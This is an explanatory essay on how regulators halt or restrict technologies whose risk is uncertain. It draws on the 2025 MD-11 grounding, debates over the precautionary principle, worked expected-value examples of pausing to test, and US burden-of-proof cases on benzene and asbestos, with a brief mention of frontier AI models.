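# How regulators halt or restrict a technology when its risk is uncertain, and whether their procedures fit frontier AI

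## What it means to halt a technology before its risk is known

Most governments let an agency stop the sale or use of a product it considers dangerous, and agencies sometimes do this while the danger is still uncertain. On 4 November 2025, for example, the left engine of a UPS cargo aircraft, a McDonnell Douglas MD-11, tore away from the wing during take-off in Louisville, Kentucky, and the crash killed 15 people. Four days later the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the United States aviation regulator, prohibited all MD-11 flights until operators had inspected and repaired their aircraft using a method it approved. The FAA's order, *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2025), lists the cause of the accident as "currently under investigation". It covered 109 aircraft on the US register, and the agency had no definitive data on what the inspections and repairs would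 cost.

Regulators of pesticides, medicines, energy and wildlife face similar decisions about whether to halt or restrict a technology before its risk is known. Governments now face such decisions about frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In June 2026, a United States order took two of these models offline. A halt is any official act that stops a technology's use or sale, temporarily or permanently. A restriction limits who may use the technology, where or how, without stopping its use or sale altogether.

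### Hazard, risk and uncertain risk

Regulators distinguish between "hazard" and "risk", which mean roughly the same thing in everyday speech. *The precautionary principle* (Bourguignon, 2015), a research paper for the European Parliament, defines a hazard as the potential of a substance or technology to harm people, property or the environment under certain conditions of exposure, and risk as the likelihood that exposure to the hazard causes harm. An engine mount that can crack is a hazard even on a parked aircraft. The risk it poses depends on how many mounts have cracks, how quickly the cracks grow and how often the aircraft fly.

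The FAA could not have answered those questions on 8 November. It faced an uncertain risk, meaning a possible harm whose probability or size nobody can estimate with confidence. Holdway's *Reducing Uncertainty* distinguishes two such situations, uncertainty and ignorance. Under uncertainty, people know fairly well what could happen but lack the evidence to put probabilities on it. Under ignorance, some of the possible outcomes have not occurred to anyone. The MD-11 was a case of uncertainty, since everyone understood what losing an engine at take-off can do. Halocarbons, the family of chemicals that includes CFCs, were for a long time closer to ignorance. Manufacturers used them widely as refrigerants from the 1930s, but Bourguignon dates scientists' suggestion that they could destroy the ozone layer to 1974. A regulator assessing the risks of refrigerators in 1940 would have had no reason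 to consider the ozone layer.

Both authors use "prevention" only for cases where the harm and its probability are well understood, and "precaution" for all other cases. A regulator can decide on a preventive measure by comparing the expected harm with the cost of avoiding it, but a precautionary measure needs another method because the expected harm can't be reliably calculated.

### The instruments

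Regulators can halt or restrict a technology with several legal instruments, which differ mainly in whether the product is already in use and in what must happen before people may use it.

| Instrument | What the authority does | How it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Refused approval | Keeps a new product off the market because its maker has not shown that it meets the safety standard | The maker returns with better evidence, or gives up |
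| Conditional approval | Lets the product onto the market on terms, such as further studies or monitoring | The authority confirms, changes or withdraws the approval |
| Restriction | Limits who may use the product, where or how | The authority relaxes the limits or tightens them |
| Emergency suspension | Stops a product before the affected party has had a full hearing | The owner meets the conditions for release, or a longer halt takes its place |
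| Moratorium | Stops a whole class of activity for a set period or until a stated event | The period runs out, or the authority renews it |
| Permanent ban | Stops use or sale with no planned return | Only a new decision or a new law can reopen the matter |

Regulators can refuse an approval or attach conditions to it only under a system of pre-market approval, in which nobody may sell a product until its maker has shown that it meets a safety standard. The other instruments can also apply to products that people already own and depend on, which makes them harder to use. The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000), guidelines from the European Union's executive, also counts gentler options, such as a research programme or a public warning, as precautionary measures, and accepts that a considered decision to do nothing may sometimes be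 the right response.

In practice, the instruments overlap. The FAA called its MD-11 order an "interim action" and set no end date. For FedEx, the suspension lasted about six months. UPS had begun retiring its MD-11s in 2023 and finished early because of the crash, according to TAG24's *Cargo plane involved in fatal Louisville crash cleared for return to flight*. Its MD-11s never returned to service, so for UPS the temporary order had much the same effect as a permanent ban. A Kentucky congressman, McGarvey (2026), urged the FAA to ground the type permanently. How long a halt lasts therefore depends less on the name of the instrument than on the conditions for release and the owner's willingness to pay to meet them.

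### Two ways of being wrong

A regulator who decides under uncertainty can make two kinds of mistake. A false alarm is halting a technology that was acceptably safe, and a missed danger is allowing one that was unacceptably harmful. Both terms depend on the technology's actual risk, so a decision that was sensible given the available evidence may still be a mistake.

In the MD-11's case, the manufacturer made the crucial judgement and missed a danger. By 2011 Boeing, which had bought the aircraft's original maker, McDonnell Douglas, had documented four failures, on three aircraft, of a part that helps hold the engines to the wings. It concluded that such a failure would not endanger a flight (WTOP News, 2026, *The MD-11 cargo planes like the one in last fall's deadly UPS*). Boeing recommended more detailed inspections, but UPS never required them and later told investigators that it had relied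 on Boeing's assurance (Funk, 2026, *UPS never required detailed inspection of part that failed before engine flew*). Boeing has since acknowledged that it misjudged the risk.

It is harder to establish whether the grounding of November 2025 also included false alarms. Some of the 109 aircraft presumably had sound parts and would have flown safely for years, so grounding them prevented no accidents and still cost money. FedEx estimated that the whole grounding could cost it up to $175 million, according to AVweb's *FedEx Resumes MD-11 Operations*. But the FAA could not tell the sound aircraft from the others, and no one can count the accidents that a halt prevents.

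With the same evidence, a regulator can usually miss fewer harmful products only by halting more safe ones, and vice versa. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 products are in use and 100 of them are unacceptably harmful. Every product shows warning signs, which tend to be stronger for the harmful ones, though the two groups overlap. A regulator that waits for strong signs might halt half of the harmful products and 5 per cent of the safe ones, leaving 50 missed dangers and 45 false alarms. If the same regulator lowered its threshold and acted on weak signs too, it might halt 90 per cent of the harmful products and 30 per cent of the safe ones, leaving 10 missed dangers and 270 false alarms.

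How probable harm must be before a regulator halts a product depends on how bad each possible mistake would be. Let *p* be the probability that the product is unacceptably harmful, *M* the loss from allowing a harmful product (a missed danger) and *F* the loss from halting an acceptable one (a false alarm). Allowing the product has an expected loss of *p* × *M*, and halting it has an expected loss of (1 − *p*) × *F*. Halting therefore has the lower expected loss whenever *p* is greater than *F* / (*F* + *M*). If a missed danger would be 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the break-even point is a 5 per cent chance of harm. When the risk is uncertain, nobody has a reliable value for *p*, and often nobody has one for *M* either. The formula shows why people who fear one mistake more than the other will set different thresholds, but the regulator still has to choose one.

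Better evidence can reduce both missed dangers and false alarms. In the invented example, a test that caught 90 of the 100 harmful products while still halting only 5 per cent of the 900 safe ones would leave 10 missed dangers and 45 false alarms. A well-designed condition for release can have a similar effect. Before letting the MD-11 fly again, the FAA required airlines to replace the suspect part, so it no longer had to treat repaired and unrepaired aircraft alike.

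Halting a technology may not always be the cautious choice. A false alarm can put lives at risk as well as lose money, because going without a technology can carry serious dangers too. The OECD's *Understanding and Applying the Precautionary Principle in the Energy Transition* uses nuclear power as its main example of these dangers. The OECD asks whether, given what people now know about climate change, avoiding nuclear energy is still the precautionary choice or whether using it is.

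### The steps of a halt

A halt typically has six steps, although an emergency can change their order and a court is involved only if someone brings a case.

A halt starts with a warning sign, such as an accident or a laboratory result. Under the European Commission's guidelines, officials should first identify the possible harm, then obtain a scientific evaluation that is as complete as possible and states how uncertain it is. They should also consider minority scientific views if the scientists who hold them are credible. When the FAA grounded MD-11 freighters, it had one crash to go on and very little time. It inferred that the same unsafe condition was likely to exist or develop in other aircraft of the same design. Boeing had already recommended a safety review, and UPS and FedEx had stopped flying their MD-11s the evening before the order, according to FreightWaves' *FAA grounds all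 MD-11 freighter aircraft for inspection*.

A halt also involves a default rule on who must prove what. The party with the burden of proof must supply the evidence and loses if that evidence falls short, so when evidence is scarce the rule can decide the outcome almost by itself. In the European Union, makers of medicines, pesticides and food additives carry the burden. For most other products, consumers and their associations must demonstrate the danger, according to EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle*, an official summary of the Commission's guidelines. A halt can shift the burden after a product is in use. Until 8 November 2025, an airline could fly a certified MD-11 unless the FAA identified an unsafe condition. From then on, the airline could not fly it without showing that it had completed an approved repair.

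The authority then weighs the interests at stake. The Commission asks it to compare acting with not acting, over both the short and the long term, and to give public health more weight than economic considerations. The FAA had no cost figures, but it was clear enough that UPS and FedEx would bear costs, since MD-11s made up about 9 per cent of UPS's fleet and 4 per cent of FedEx's. The day after the order, Duster (2025), in *Some UPS and FedEx planes are grounded*, asked what it meant for holiday shipping.

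Regulators choose the measure in a separate step, because a serious danger does not always call for the most severe response. The Commission wants measures to be proportional to the level of protection society has chosen, and it wants officials to consider less restrictive alternatives that protect people equally well. It also notes that an incomplete risk assessment may leave few options. While nobody knew which part of the MD-11 had failed, for example, the FAA could hardly order airlines to check that part, so stopping every flight was the only measure sure to cover the fault.

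Courts may then review the halt, usually with some deference. According to the Commission, the EU's Court of Justice asks whether an institution with broad discretion made a manifest error, misused its power or clearly exceeded the limits of that discretion. The court does not weigh the interests again. In an emergency, a regulator may act before hearing from the public. The FAA invited public comments only after its order had taken effect, relying on the "good cause" exception in the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute on how US agencies make rules.

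The last step is lifting or renewal. According to the Commission, a precautionary measure should last as long as the data are inadequate and the risk is too high for society to accept, rather than for a fixed period. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents in the United States, reported on 20 November 2025 that the part had fatigue cracks. The FAA's second directive, also titled *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2025), superseded the first. In May 2026 the agency approved Boeing's plan to replace a bearing and step up inspections, and FedEx resumed flights. The FAA needed a repair it trusted rather than a full account of the crash, so it did not wait for the accident investigation to end. According to LEX18's *Louisville marks one year since deadly UPS flight crash that killed 15*, the NTSB had still not issued its final report,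 which should name a probable cause, a year after the crash.

### Where the precautionary idea comes from

The precautionary principle is a family of rules that permit or require protective action before science has established a harm. According to Bourguignon, it originated in German law as the *Vorsorgeprinzip*, or "foresight principle", during the preparation of air pollution legislation in the 1970s. In the best-known version, Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration of 1992, states agreed that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. Principle 15 does not specify what a government should do. The Wingspread statement, from a 1998 conference sponsored by the Science and Environmental Health Network, an American organisation, goes further in two respects.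 As Holdway points out, it refers simply to "threats of harm", without requiring that the harm be serious, and it places the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. The European Commission's Communication of 2000 sets conditions for invoking the principle and for the measures that follow, partly to keep governments from using precaution to disguise trade protection. There is still dispute over which of these versions, if any, can guide an actual decision.

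### What makes a halt contested

People who argue about a halt may disagree about the danger, and also about whose interests count and for how much. Both disagreements were present when the MD-11 returned to service. Jeff Guzzetti, a former accident investigator for the FAA and the NTSB, told reporters that he was confident in the repair and surprised that the grounding had lasted so long, while lawyers for some of the victims' families still hoped that the FAA would examine the repair thoroughly. Inspections and flight experience could in principle settle that dispute, which is largely about engineering, but not how much weight FedEx's business should carry against the safety of people who live and work near the runway. The dead included three employees and eight customers of a Louisville auto-parts business, according to its owner, Sean Garber, and none of them had any part in the choice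 to keep the aircraft flying.

Bourguignon uses the term "ambiguity" for cases where a risk has several sides and people disagree about how large they are and which matters most. The wording of the precautionary principle does not settle such disagreements, because terms such as "serious" already involve value judgements. Holdway gives the example of a dam that would kill a river's trout. Engineers could later remove the dam, and someone could restock the river with non-native trout. Biologists can describe what the river would lose, but whether the damage is irreversible depends on whether the new fish make up for the old ones, and that depends on what people value about the river. The Commission accepts that such decisions involve value judgements, and treats setting the level of risk a society should accept as a political responsibility. The evidence reviewed by the OECD indicates that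 officials apply the principle with a great deal of discretion, often in heavily politicised settings. The OECD finds no consistent national habits of caution, and attributes the differences between countries to the particular risks that people in each country worry about.

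## The precautionary principle as a rule for deciding

The precautionary principle comes in many versions, and people who argue about it often have different ones in mind. *A Precautionary Tale* summarises Per Sandin's method of comparing them by the threat, degree of uncertainty and action each describes, and by whether each orders the action or only permits it. The Rio Declaration is permissive, since it rules out one excuse for postponing action but doesn't order anyone to act. Applegate (2002), in *The Taming of the Precautionary Principle*, adds that a decision made under uncertainty is tentative, so versions also differ on whether someone must revisit the decision and who must supply the new evidence. Rio does not assign the burden of proof to anyone.

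### From permission to prohibition

Richard Stewart, an American legal scholar, distinguished four versions, which Sunstein (2002) restated in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*.

| Version | When it applies | What it asks of the regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Non-preclusion | An activity poses a risk of substantial harm, but scientists are not certain of it | Not to treat the missing certainty as a bar to regulating |
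| Margin of safety | The regulator is limiting an activity | To set the limit lower than the level at which nobody has found or predicted harm |
| Best available technology | An activity might cause substantial harm | To require the best available technology, unless supporters of the activity show that it poses no appreciable risk |
| Prohibition | An activity might cause substantial harm | To forbid the activity, unless its supporters show that it poses no appreciable risk |

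Suppose laboratory tests suggest, but don't prove, that a new pesticide harms bees. Under the non-preclusion version, the regulator may act on those tests but doesn't have to. Under the margin-of-safety version, if bees seemed unharmed at 10 grams per hectare, the regulator might cap use at 1 gram. The best-available-technology version would let farmers spray only with the equipment that best kept the pesticide away from flowers. The prohibition version would ban the pesticide. The maker could avoid the equipment rule or the ban by showing that the pesticide poses no appreciable risk.

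The non-preclusion version and the Rio wording are the standard examples of a "weak" precautionary principle. Percival writes in *Who's Afraid of the Precautionary Principle?* that representatives of 178 nations signed the Rio wording. Hardly anyone objects to weak versions. Sunstein calls them a truism, but a useful one because some people still demand certainty. In one survey, nearly a fifth of Americans agreed that nobody should take costly steps against global warming until its seriousness was certain. But a weak version doesn't tell regulators which measure to choose. After the MD-11 crash, it would have allowed the FAA to ground the aircraft, order inspections between flights or wait for the accident investigators.

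"Strong" versions of the precautionary principle require regulators to act. Stewart (2002), in *Environmental regulatory decision making under uncertainty*, defines them as those that oblige regulators to prohibit activities with uncertain risks or impose technology controls on them. He rejects these versions. The margin-of-safety version falls between the weak and strong versions because it makes caution compulsory without requiring anyone to prove that a product is safe.

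Sunstein takes the strong precautionary principle to require regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the economic costs are high. To avoid absurdity, he adds that the risk must have some minimal scientific plausibility. Sachs (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, defines the principle more narrowly. When an activity poses a *serious* threat to health or the environment, regulation should apply by default, even if scientists don't fully understand the threat, and whoever proposes the activity must overcome that default.

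The strong principle appeals to people who think governments have acted too late. Peterson (2006) traces the pressure for anticipatory action to cases of serious damage, some of which came to light many years after someone had identified the hazard and no one had acted on it. A handbook for advocates among the environmental-justice documents of California's environmental agency (CalEPA 2003) objects that the public has usually had to prove an activity dangerous, while the businesses behind it were presumed innocent.

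### The argument that the strong principle forbids everything

Sunstein's objection to the strong principle is not that it is too strict, but that it gives no guidance at all. His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The strong principle forbids any course of action that carries a possible risk of significant harm, even if the evidence for that risk is speculative.
2. Regulating a product and leaving it alone are both courses of action, so the principle applies to each of them.
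3. In the cases that regulators actually face, every course of action carries a possible risk of significant harm.
4. The principle therefore forbids every option, including doing nothing, and cannot tell a regulator which one to choose.

Most of Sunstein's evidence concerns the claim that every option is risky. A regulation can deprive people of protection, as when long safety trials keep a good medicine from patients who need it. It can also push people towards substitutes that have their own dangers. A country that gives up nuclear power will probably burn more coal, and the materials that replace asbestos carry risks too. Regulation also costs money, and people with less money tend to be less healthy. Estimates of the regulatory spending that causes one death range from $7 million to $50 million. Sunstein notes that researchers dispute both the effect and its mechanism, but a principle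 that counts speculative risks would have to count this one.

He applies this argument to arsenic in American drinking water. In the worst case, the existing limit of 50 parts per billion might cause more than 100 deaths a year. The proposed limit of 10 parts per billion would cost over $200 million a year and might save as few as six lives. By the most pessimistic estimates of how spending affects health, spending $200 million might itself cause 30 to 40 deaths. The head of the Environmental Protection Agency also worried that the expense would close some local water systems and drive households to private wells, where arsenic levels could be higher. Keeping the old limit and adopting the new one both carry a possible risk of significant harm, so the strong principle, as Sunstein defines it, forbids both.

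Yet many people are sure that the principle gives them an answer. Sunstein argues that it seems to because psychological biases lead them to look at only some of the risks. People feel a loss more keenly than a missed gain of the same size, so they notice the harm a new product might do more than the good it would do. They also tend to assume that nature is benign, fear the dangers that come most easily to mind, overlook the wider effects of regulation and neglect probability. In an experiment he cites, people stated what they would pay to avoid a possible $20 penalty or a possible electric shock. When the chance rose from 1 to 99 per cent, the median payment rose from $1 to $18 for the penalty, but only from $7 to $10 for the shock. Someone who fears a product in this way may support strict controls on a very unlikely harm, even if the controls create a more likely one.

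### Which premises the replies reject

Sachs rejects the first premise. He argues that Sunstein based his definition on some of the most extreme statements of the principle, and that most formulations, including his own, allow activities whose risks are tolerable. Applegate agrees that none of the international texts requires an outright ban in all cases. Sunstein anticipated this objection and answered that his reading fits the principle's most enthusiastic supporters and, with modest variations, many legal texts. Even if that is true, it doesn't extend his criticism to a version with a threshold of seriousness. The arsenic case becomes easier once only credible threats count. Sachs points out that nobody has explained how to estimate how many households would switch to private wells, or how much worse their water would be. He sees no reason to give such a speculative danger the same weight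 as a well-documented one.

He also argues that lawmakers choose a cautious default even when either choice could lead to deaths. All fifty American states prohibit practising medicine without a licence. Licensing limits the supply of doctors, and 65 million Americans live in areas the federal government classifies as short of health professionals. Yet few people would consider it equally cautious to let untrained surgeons operate. Lawmakers can also account for the competing danger in the rule itself. Bans on the insecticide DDT threatened to increase deaths from malaria, so the Stockholm Convention prohibited DDT in general but exempted countries that register to use it against mosquitoes. Under REACH, the European Union's chemicals law, a substance of "very high concern" cannot be sold after a set date unless the manufacturer can show, among other things, that its social and economic benefits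 exceed its risks.

These examples are good evidence that strong precaution needn't paralyse a legislature, but they don't quite show that legislators chose by applying the precautionary principle. Legislators license doctors because they have compared two dangers and believe that unqualified doctors would do more harm than a shortage does. Sunstein had already said that a principle amended to avoid paralysis starts to look like ordinary weighing of risks. Sachs's best answer is that the principle still determines what happens while the evidence is missing, and who has to gather it, by assigning the burden of proof. He does not want to apply it everywhere, because an epidemic has no proponent who could carry the burden, and liability and insurance already deal tolerably well with the risks of chainsaws and skydiving.

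The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), narrows the principle in another way. He interprets it as a case of maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Maximin would be far too cautious as a general rule, so Gardiner limits it to situations that meet three conditions from John Rawls: the decision-maker has no reliable probabilities, cares relatively little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and could face unacceptable outcomes under the other options. Gardiner adds that only realistic outcomes should count.

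Under these conditions, maximin doesn't apply to most of Sunstein's cases, so it doesn't contradict itself there. The choice between nuclear power and coal doesn't meet the conditions, because the cautious option is unacceptable if avoiding a reactor accident means more deaths from air pollution and a warmer climate. The MD-11 case comes closer to meeting them, because the FAA had no reliable probability of another engine loss and a second crash would have been unacceptable. Someone living under the flight path might say that the forgone flights mattered relatively little, but FedEx would probably disagree. Sunstein also objects to maximin because acting on worst cases draws effort towards whatever people understand least, and gathering information is often the better response.

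Daniel Steel keeps more of the strong principle and accepts Sunstein's second premise, that the principle applies to regulation too. In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015), he requires a precaution to be proportional, which includes being consistent and efficient. A precaution is consistent if the version of the principle that supports it does not also count against it. Efficiency means preferring, among consistent precautions, those with lower costs and fewer side effects. A regulator using this test would first decide how severe a harm must be and how strong the evidence for it must be, then apply the same thresholds to the precaution. If a plausible mechanism for accidents is enough evidence to reject nuclear power, a plausible mechanism for climate harm is enough to reject coal, so the regulator could not replace nuclear power with coal. The regulator might still choose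 wind power or, under a stricter standard of evidence, leave the reactors running.

Steel's test prevents the practice Sunstein criticizes most, which is examining a product's risks closely and the ban's risks hardly at all. But it doesn't settle where the thresholds should be, and a regulator who wants a particular answer may be able to find thresholds that produce it. The paralysis argument succeeds against the strong principle as Sunstein defines it, but not against versions that apply a threshold for evidence and harm to every option. Those versions require far more information about the alternatives than the slogan "better safe than sorry" suggests.

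### The value of waiting

Besides allowing or restricting a product, regulators can often pause to learn more. Economists have an argument for pausing that doesn't depend on fear of disaster. Stewart thinks uncertainty alone does not justify precaution, but still wants regulators to consider the value of getting more information before a risky activity goes ahead.

Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made the argument in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), as did Claude Henry in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty* (1974). A government that floods a valley for a reservoir cannot undo the decision if it later learns that the valley was worth more, whereas a government that waits can still build the following year. A calculation that compares only the average benefits of building and preserving leaves out the value of being able to act on new information,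 and so favours the irreversible step too often. This value exists even for a government that is indifferent to risk, provided that waiting is reversible and that useful information will arrive.

The prospect of better information does not always justify more caution today. Christian Gollier, Bruno Jullien and Nicolas Treich, in *Scientific Progress and Irreversibility* (2000), studied harms that build up over time, such as those from greenhouse gases. Expecting to learn more is a reason to keep options open, but it also means that society will manage the danger better later, which makes some exposure today less worrying. In the class of preferences for which the paper gives a clear result, the prospect of learning justifies more caution only if people's "prudence", meaning how strongly an uncertain future makes them save, is more than twice their aversion to risk.

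An invented example shows how much a pause can be worth. Suppose a product yields 5 units of benefit a year for 10 years and has a 2 per cent chance of being dangerous, in which case it causes a loss of 1,000. Allowing it now has an expected value of 50 − 20 = 30, and banning it has a value of 0. With only these two options, a regulator that maximises expected value would allow the product, since a ban would be better only if the chance of danger were above 5 per cent.

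Now suppose a one-year pause would allow a perfect test. The pause loses one year of benefits, leaving 45. After the year, the regulator approves the product if it is safe, which has a 98 per cent chance, and bans it otherwise. The expected value of pausing is 0.98 × 45 = 44.1, well above the 30 from immediate approval. A perfect test would justify a pause of almost four years.

Real tests miss things. Let *d* be the share of dangerous products that the test catches, and assume for now that it raises no false alarms. Safe products still contribute 44.1. A dangerous product that slips through yields 45 in benefits and then costs 1,000, a net loss of 955, and this happens with probability 0.02 × (1 − *d*). The value of the pause is therefore:

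44.1 − 0.02 × (1 − *d*) × 955 = 25 + 19.1*d*

This exceeds 30 only when *d* is greater than 5 / 19.1, so a year's wait is worthwhile only if the test catches more than about 26 per cent of dangerous products. If the regulator learns nothing during the pause, the pause is worth 25, which is worse than immediate approval. If the test also wrongly flagged 5 per cent of safe products as dangerous, the threshold would rise to about 38 per cent.

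The result assumes that later benefits count as much as earlier ones, that the test costs nothing, and that dangerous products that nobody detects still yield their benefits. It also assumes that the loss is just as likely and just as large over nine years of sales as over ten, and that nobody can prevent it once the product is on the market. If monitoring during the first year of sales would instead always reveal the danger in time to withdraw the product, allowing it immediately would be worth 49.1, more than any pause.

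The pause must also be reversible, which the MD-11 grounding was not for UPS. In the example, if a year without sales led the company to abandon a safe product about a third of the time, even a perfect test would no longer be worth the wait.

### Where the calculation breaks down

The most obvious gap is that a real regulator would rarely know the 2 per cent figure. The table below shows how the results change as that figure varies. The last column gives the share of dangerous products a test must catch for the pause to be better than both allowing and banning the product, again assuming no false alarms.

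| Chance that the product is dangerous | Value of allowing it now | Value of a pause with a perfect test | Share the test must catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 45 | 44.8 | No test is good enough |
| 1% | 40 | 44.6 | 52% |
| 2% | 30 | 44.1 | 26% |
| 5% | 0 | 42.8 | 10% |
| 10% | −50 | 40.5 | 58% |

The required share rises again at 10 per cent because the pause then has to be worth more than a ban, and each dangerous product it lets through greatly reduces its value. The probability matters a great deal if the test is mediocre but hardly at all if the test is very good, because the pause is then worth between 40 and 45 throughout the table, while the value of immediate approval ranges from 45 to −50.

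A regulator also may not know how good its test is. To measure how often the test detects dangerous products, the regulator needs products already known to be dangerous, and there may be none for a new technology. Tests are also designed only for harms that someone has thought of. In 1940, for example, nobody testing CFC refrigerants would have checked for damage to the ozone layer. The European Environment Agency considers such surprises inevitable, however sophisticated the science, but doesn't see this as a reason to oppose all innovation.

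Harms with no upper limit cause a different problem. If the chance of danger stays at 2 per cent but the possible loss rises from 1,000 to 10,000, a test must now catch 78 per cent of dangerous products before a pause is better than a ban. At a loss of 100,000, it must catch about 98 per cent. If the loss is unlimited and its probability stays the same, a pause is worse than a ban whenever the test can miss a dangerous product. But if someone can describe an unlimited loss from going without the product, the same arithmetic can also rule out the ban, and the regulator again faces Sunstein's paralysis. Expected values remain usable only if the probability of a loss falls fast enough as its size increases. For catastrophes that have never happened, there is no record to check this against. Gardiner's restriction to realistic outcomes is one way to limit such cases, but somebody has to decide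 which outcomes are realistic.

The calculation also adds up everyone's gains and losses as if they belonged to one person. Suppose the product's customers receive all the benefits and people living near the factory would suffer all the harm. Immediate approval gives the customers 50 and the neighbours an expected loss of 20. A pause with a perfect test gives the customers 44.1 and the neighbours no loss. The pause is better by 14.1 in total, but it leaves the customers 5.9 worse off, so they would vote against it. The neighbours would prefer a ban to any pause with an imperfect test, because they bear all the danger the test misses and gain nothing from the product.

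Applegate cites the legal scholar Mark Geistfeld, who sees the precautionary principle as an answer to this problem. Regulators will make mistakes under uncertainty, and someone has to bear the consequences. In Geistfeld's view, the principle puts that burden on those who benefit directly from the hazardous activity and tries to spare those the activity might injure. Officials can still assess risks and compare costs with benefits, but they should use the values that the potential victims would reasonably choose. That is attractive when the beneficiaries are shareholders and the victims are neighbours who never agreed to the risk. Sunstein warns that the principle can also burden vulnerable people. In some poor countries, DDT is the cheapest and most effective protection against malaria, so the people who depend on it most are among those least able to bear a ban.

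## Who has to prove what, and how strongly

Regulators are seldom free to pick whichever option has the lowest expected loss, because legislators usually decide beforehand who carries the burden of proof.

Lawyers separate two duties within the burden of proof. One is to produce evidence, for example by paying for animal studies. The party with the other duty loses if the evidence, whoever produced it, leaves the question open. One party often has both duties, but a government may order a manufacturer to test a chemical and still be unable to restrict it unless the results show harm. The standard of proof is how strong the evidence must be for the party with the burden to win. Legislators can vary both how large a risk must be before it counts and how sure the regulator must be about it. Applegate also considers when the evidence is due. A maker that must supply a study before its first sale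 is in a very different position from one that can sell for ten years first.

### The same data under two rules

Suppose 1,000 people have used a product and none has suffered a particular injury. Surgeons were in this position when keyhole surgery spread and some of them reported series of operations without a death. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues reminded them that a complication nobody has seen can still happen, and recommended a simple formula for estimating how common it might be.

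The formula is the three-over-n rule. Let *p* be the chance that any one user suffers the injury, and assume that one user's injury does not affect another's chances. The probability that all *n* users escape is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper bound is the value of *p* at which such a clean record would have only a 5 per cent chance of occurring:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. For 1,000 users the bound is 3 in 1,000. If the risk were any higher, a clean record would have been unlikely. The bound is not an estimate of the risk, which could be zero. Eypasch and colleagues advise using the rule only for groups of more than 30.

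If the law requires the regulator to prove harm, these data give it no injured user to point to, so it cannot act and the product stays on sale. If the law instead requires the maker to show with 95 per cent confidence that the risk is below 1 in 10,000, the maker cannot sell, because the data are consistent with a risk 30 times that high.

The maker could meet the second test by showing no injuries among 30,000 users, or among about 7,000 if the law required only 50 per cent confidence. But even with a large trial, some products that are safe enough will fail the test, because they may still injure someone during the trial.

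| True risk | Chance of no injuries among 1,000 users | Chance of no injuries among 30,000 users |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 99% | 74% |
| 1 in 20,000 | 95% | 22% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | Practically none |

A product with half the permitted risk would fail the 30,000-person trial nearly four times in five, even though it is within the limit. If 1,000 people used a product with ten times the permitted risk, there would be a more than one-in-three chance that none of them was harmed, and an agency that had to prove harm from that record would miss the danger.

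Upper bounds can also mislead a regulator that uses them in further calculations. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using them to be conservative may have the opposite effect, and recommends using everything known about the risk instead. For example, an old treatment might injure 2 patients in 1,000, while a new one has injured none of its first 1,000. A regulator that used the upper bound for the new treatment would put its risk at 3 in 1,000 and keep the old one, although the new treatment is probably safer.

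### When the agency must prove harm

In the United States, the agency usually has the burden of proof. The leading case concerned benzene, a chemical in motor fuel and solvents that causes leukaemia at high exposures. In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut the permitted concentration in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1, although it had little evidence of harm at 10. Its policy was to assume that no exposure to a carcinogen was safe unless industry proved otherwise, and to set the lowest limit that industry could feasibly meet.

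The best evidence of leukaemia at low benzene exposures came from a Dow Chemical study of 594 workers. Three had died of the disease, compared with an expected 0.2, and none of the three appeared to have breathed more than 2 to 9 parts per million. Chance alone would produce three or more deaths in only about one such group in 870. Yet the researchers did not regard this as proof that benzene was the cause, because all three men had probably worked with other suspected carcinogens, and nobody in the study with much heavier benzene exposure had died of leukaemia.

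In 1980 the U.S. Supreme Court struck down OSHA's new benzene limit in *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute*, usually called the Benzene decision. Justice Stevens, writing for a plurality, held that OSHA had to show it was "at least more likely than not" that long-term exposure to 10 parts per million posed a significant risk. A workplace could be safe without being free of risk. He wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying from chlorinated water could not be significant, but that a reasonable person might well consider a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from petrol vapour significant. Where to draw the line between them was largely a policy choice for OSHA, which could use the best available evidence and did not need scientific certainty.

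OSHA lost mainly because it hadn't tried to estimate the risk. An industry witness had offered a worst-case estimate of two deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers. Over a 45-year working life, that comes to about 1 worker in 2,000, half the risk in Stevens's example. OSHA rejected the estimate instead of using it. Justice Marshall objected in dissent that the ruling would make agencies wait for deaths or invent findings of significance from inadequate data. OSHA eventually met its burden of proof in 1987, when it reissued the limit of 1 part per million with a numerical risk assessment, but by then workers had waited nine years for the limit.

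The danger was much better established in the asbestos case, but the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) still lost. It began work on asbestos in 1979, reviewed more than 100 studies and in 1989 banned almost all products containing asbestos under the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA), the 1976 federal chemicals law. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, set aside most of the ban in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991).

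At the time, TSCA required the EPA to use the "least burdensome" measure that gave adequate protection. The court concluded that the EPA had to prove more to justify a ban than to justify a milder rule. The agency had to show that asbestos was dangerous and that labels, workplace controls and other intermediate measures would not reduce the risk enough. The EPA had calculated the effects of a ban and of taking no further action, but not the costs and benefits of the options in between.

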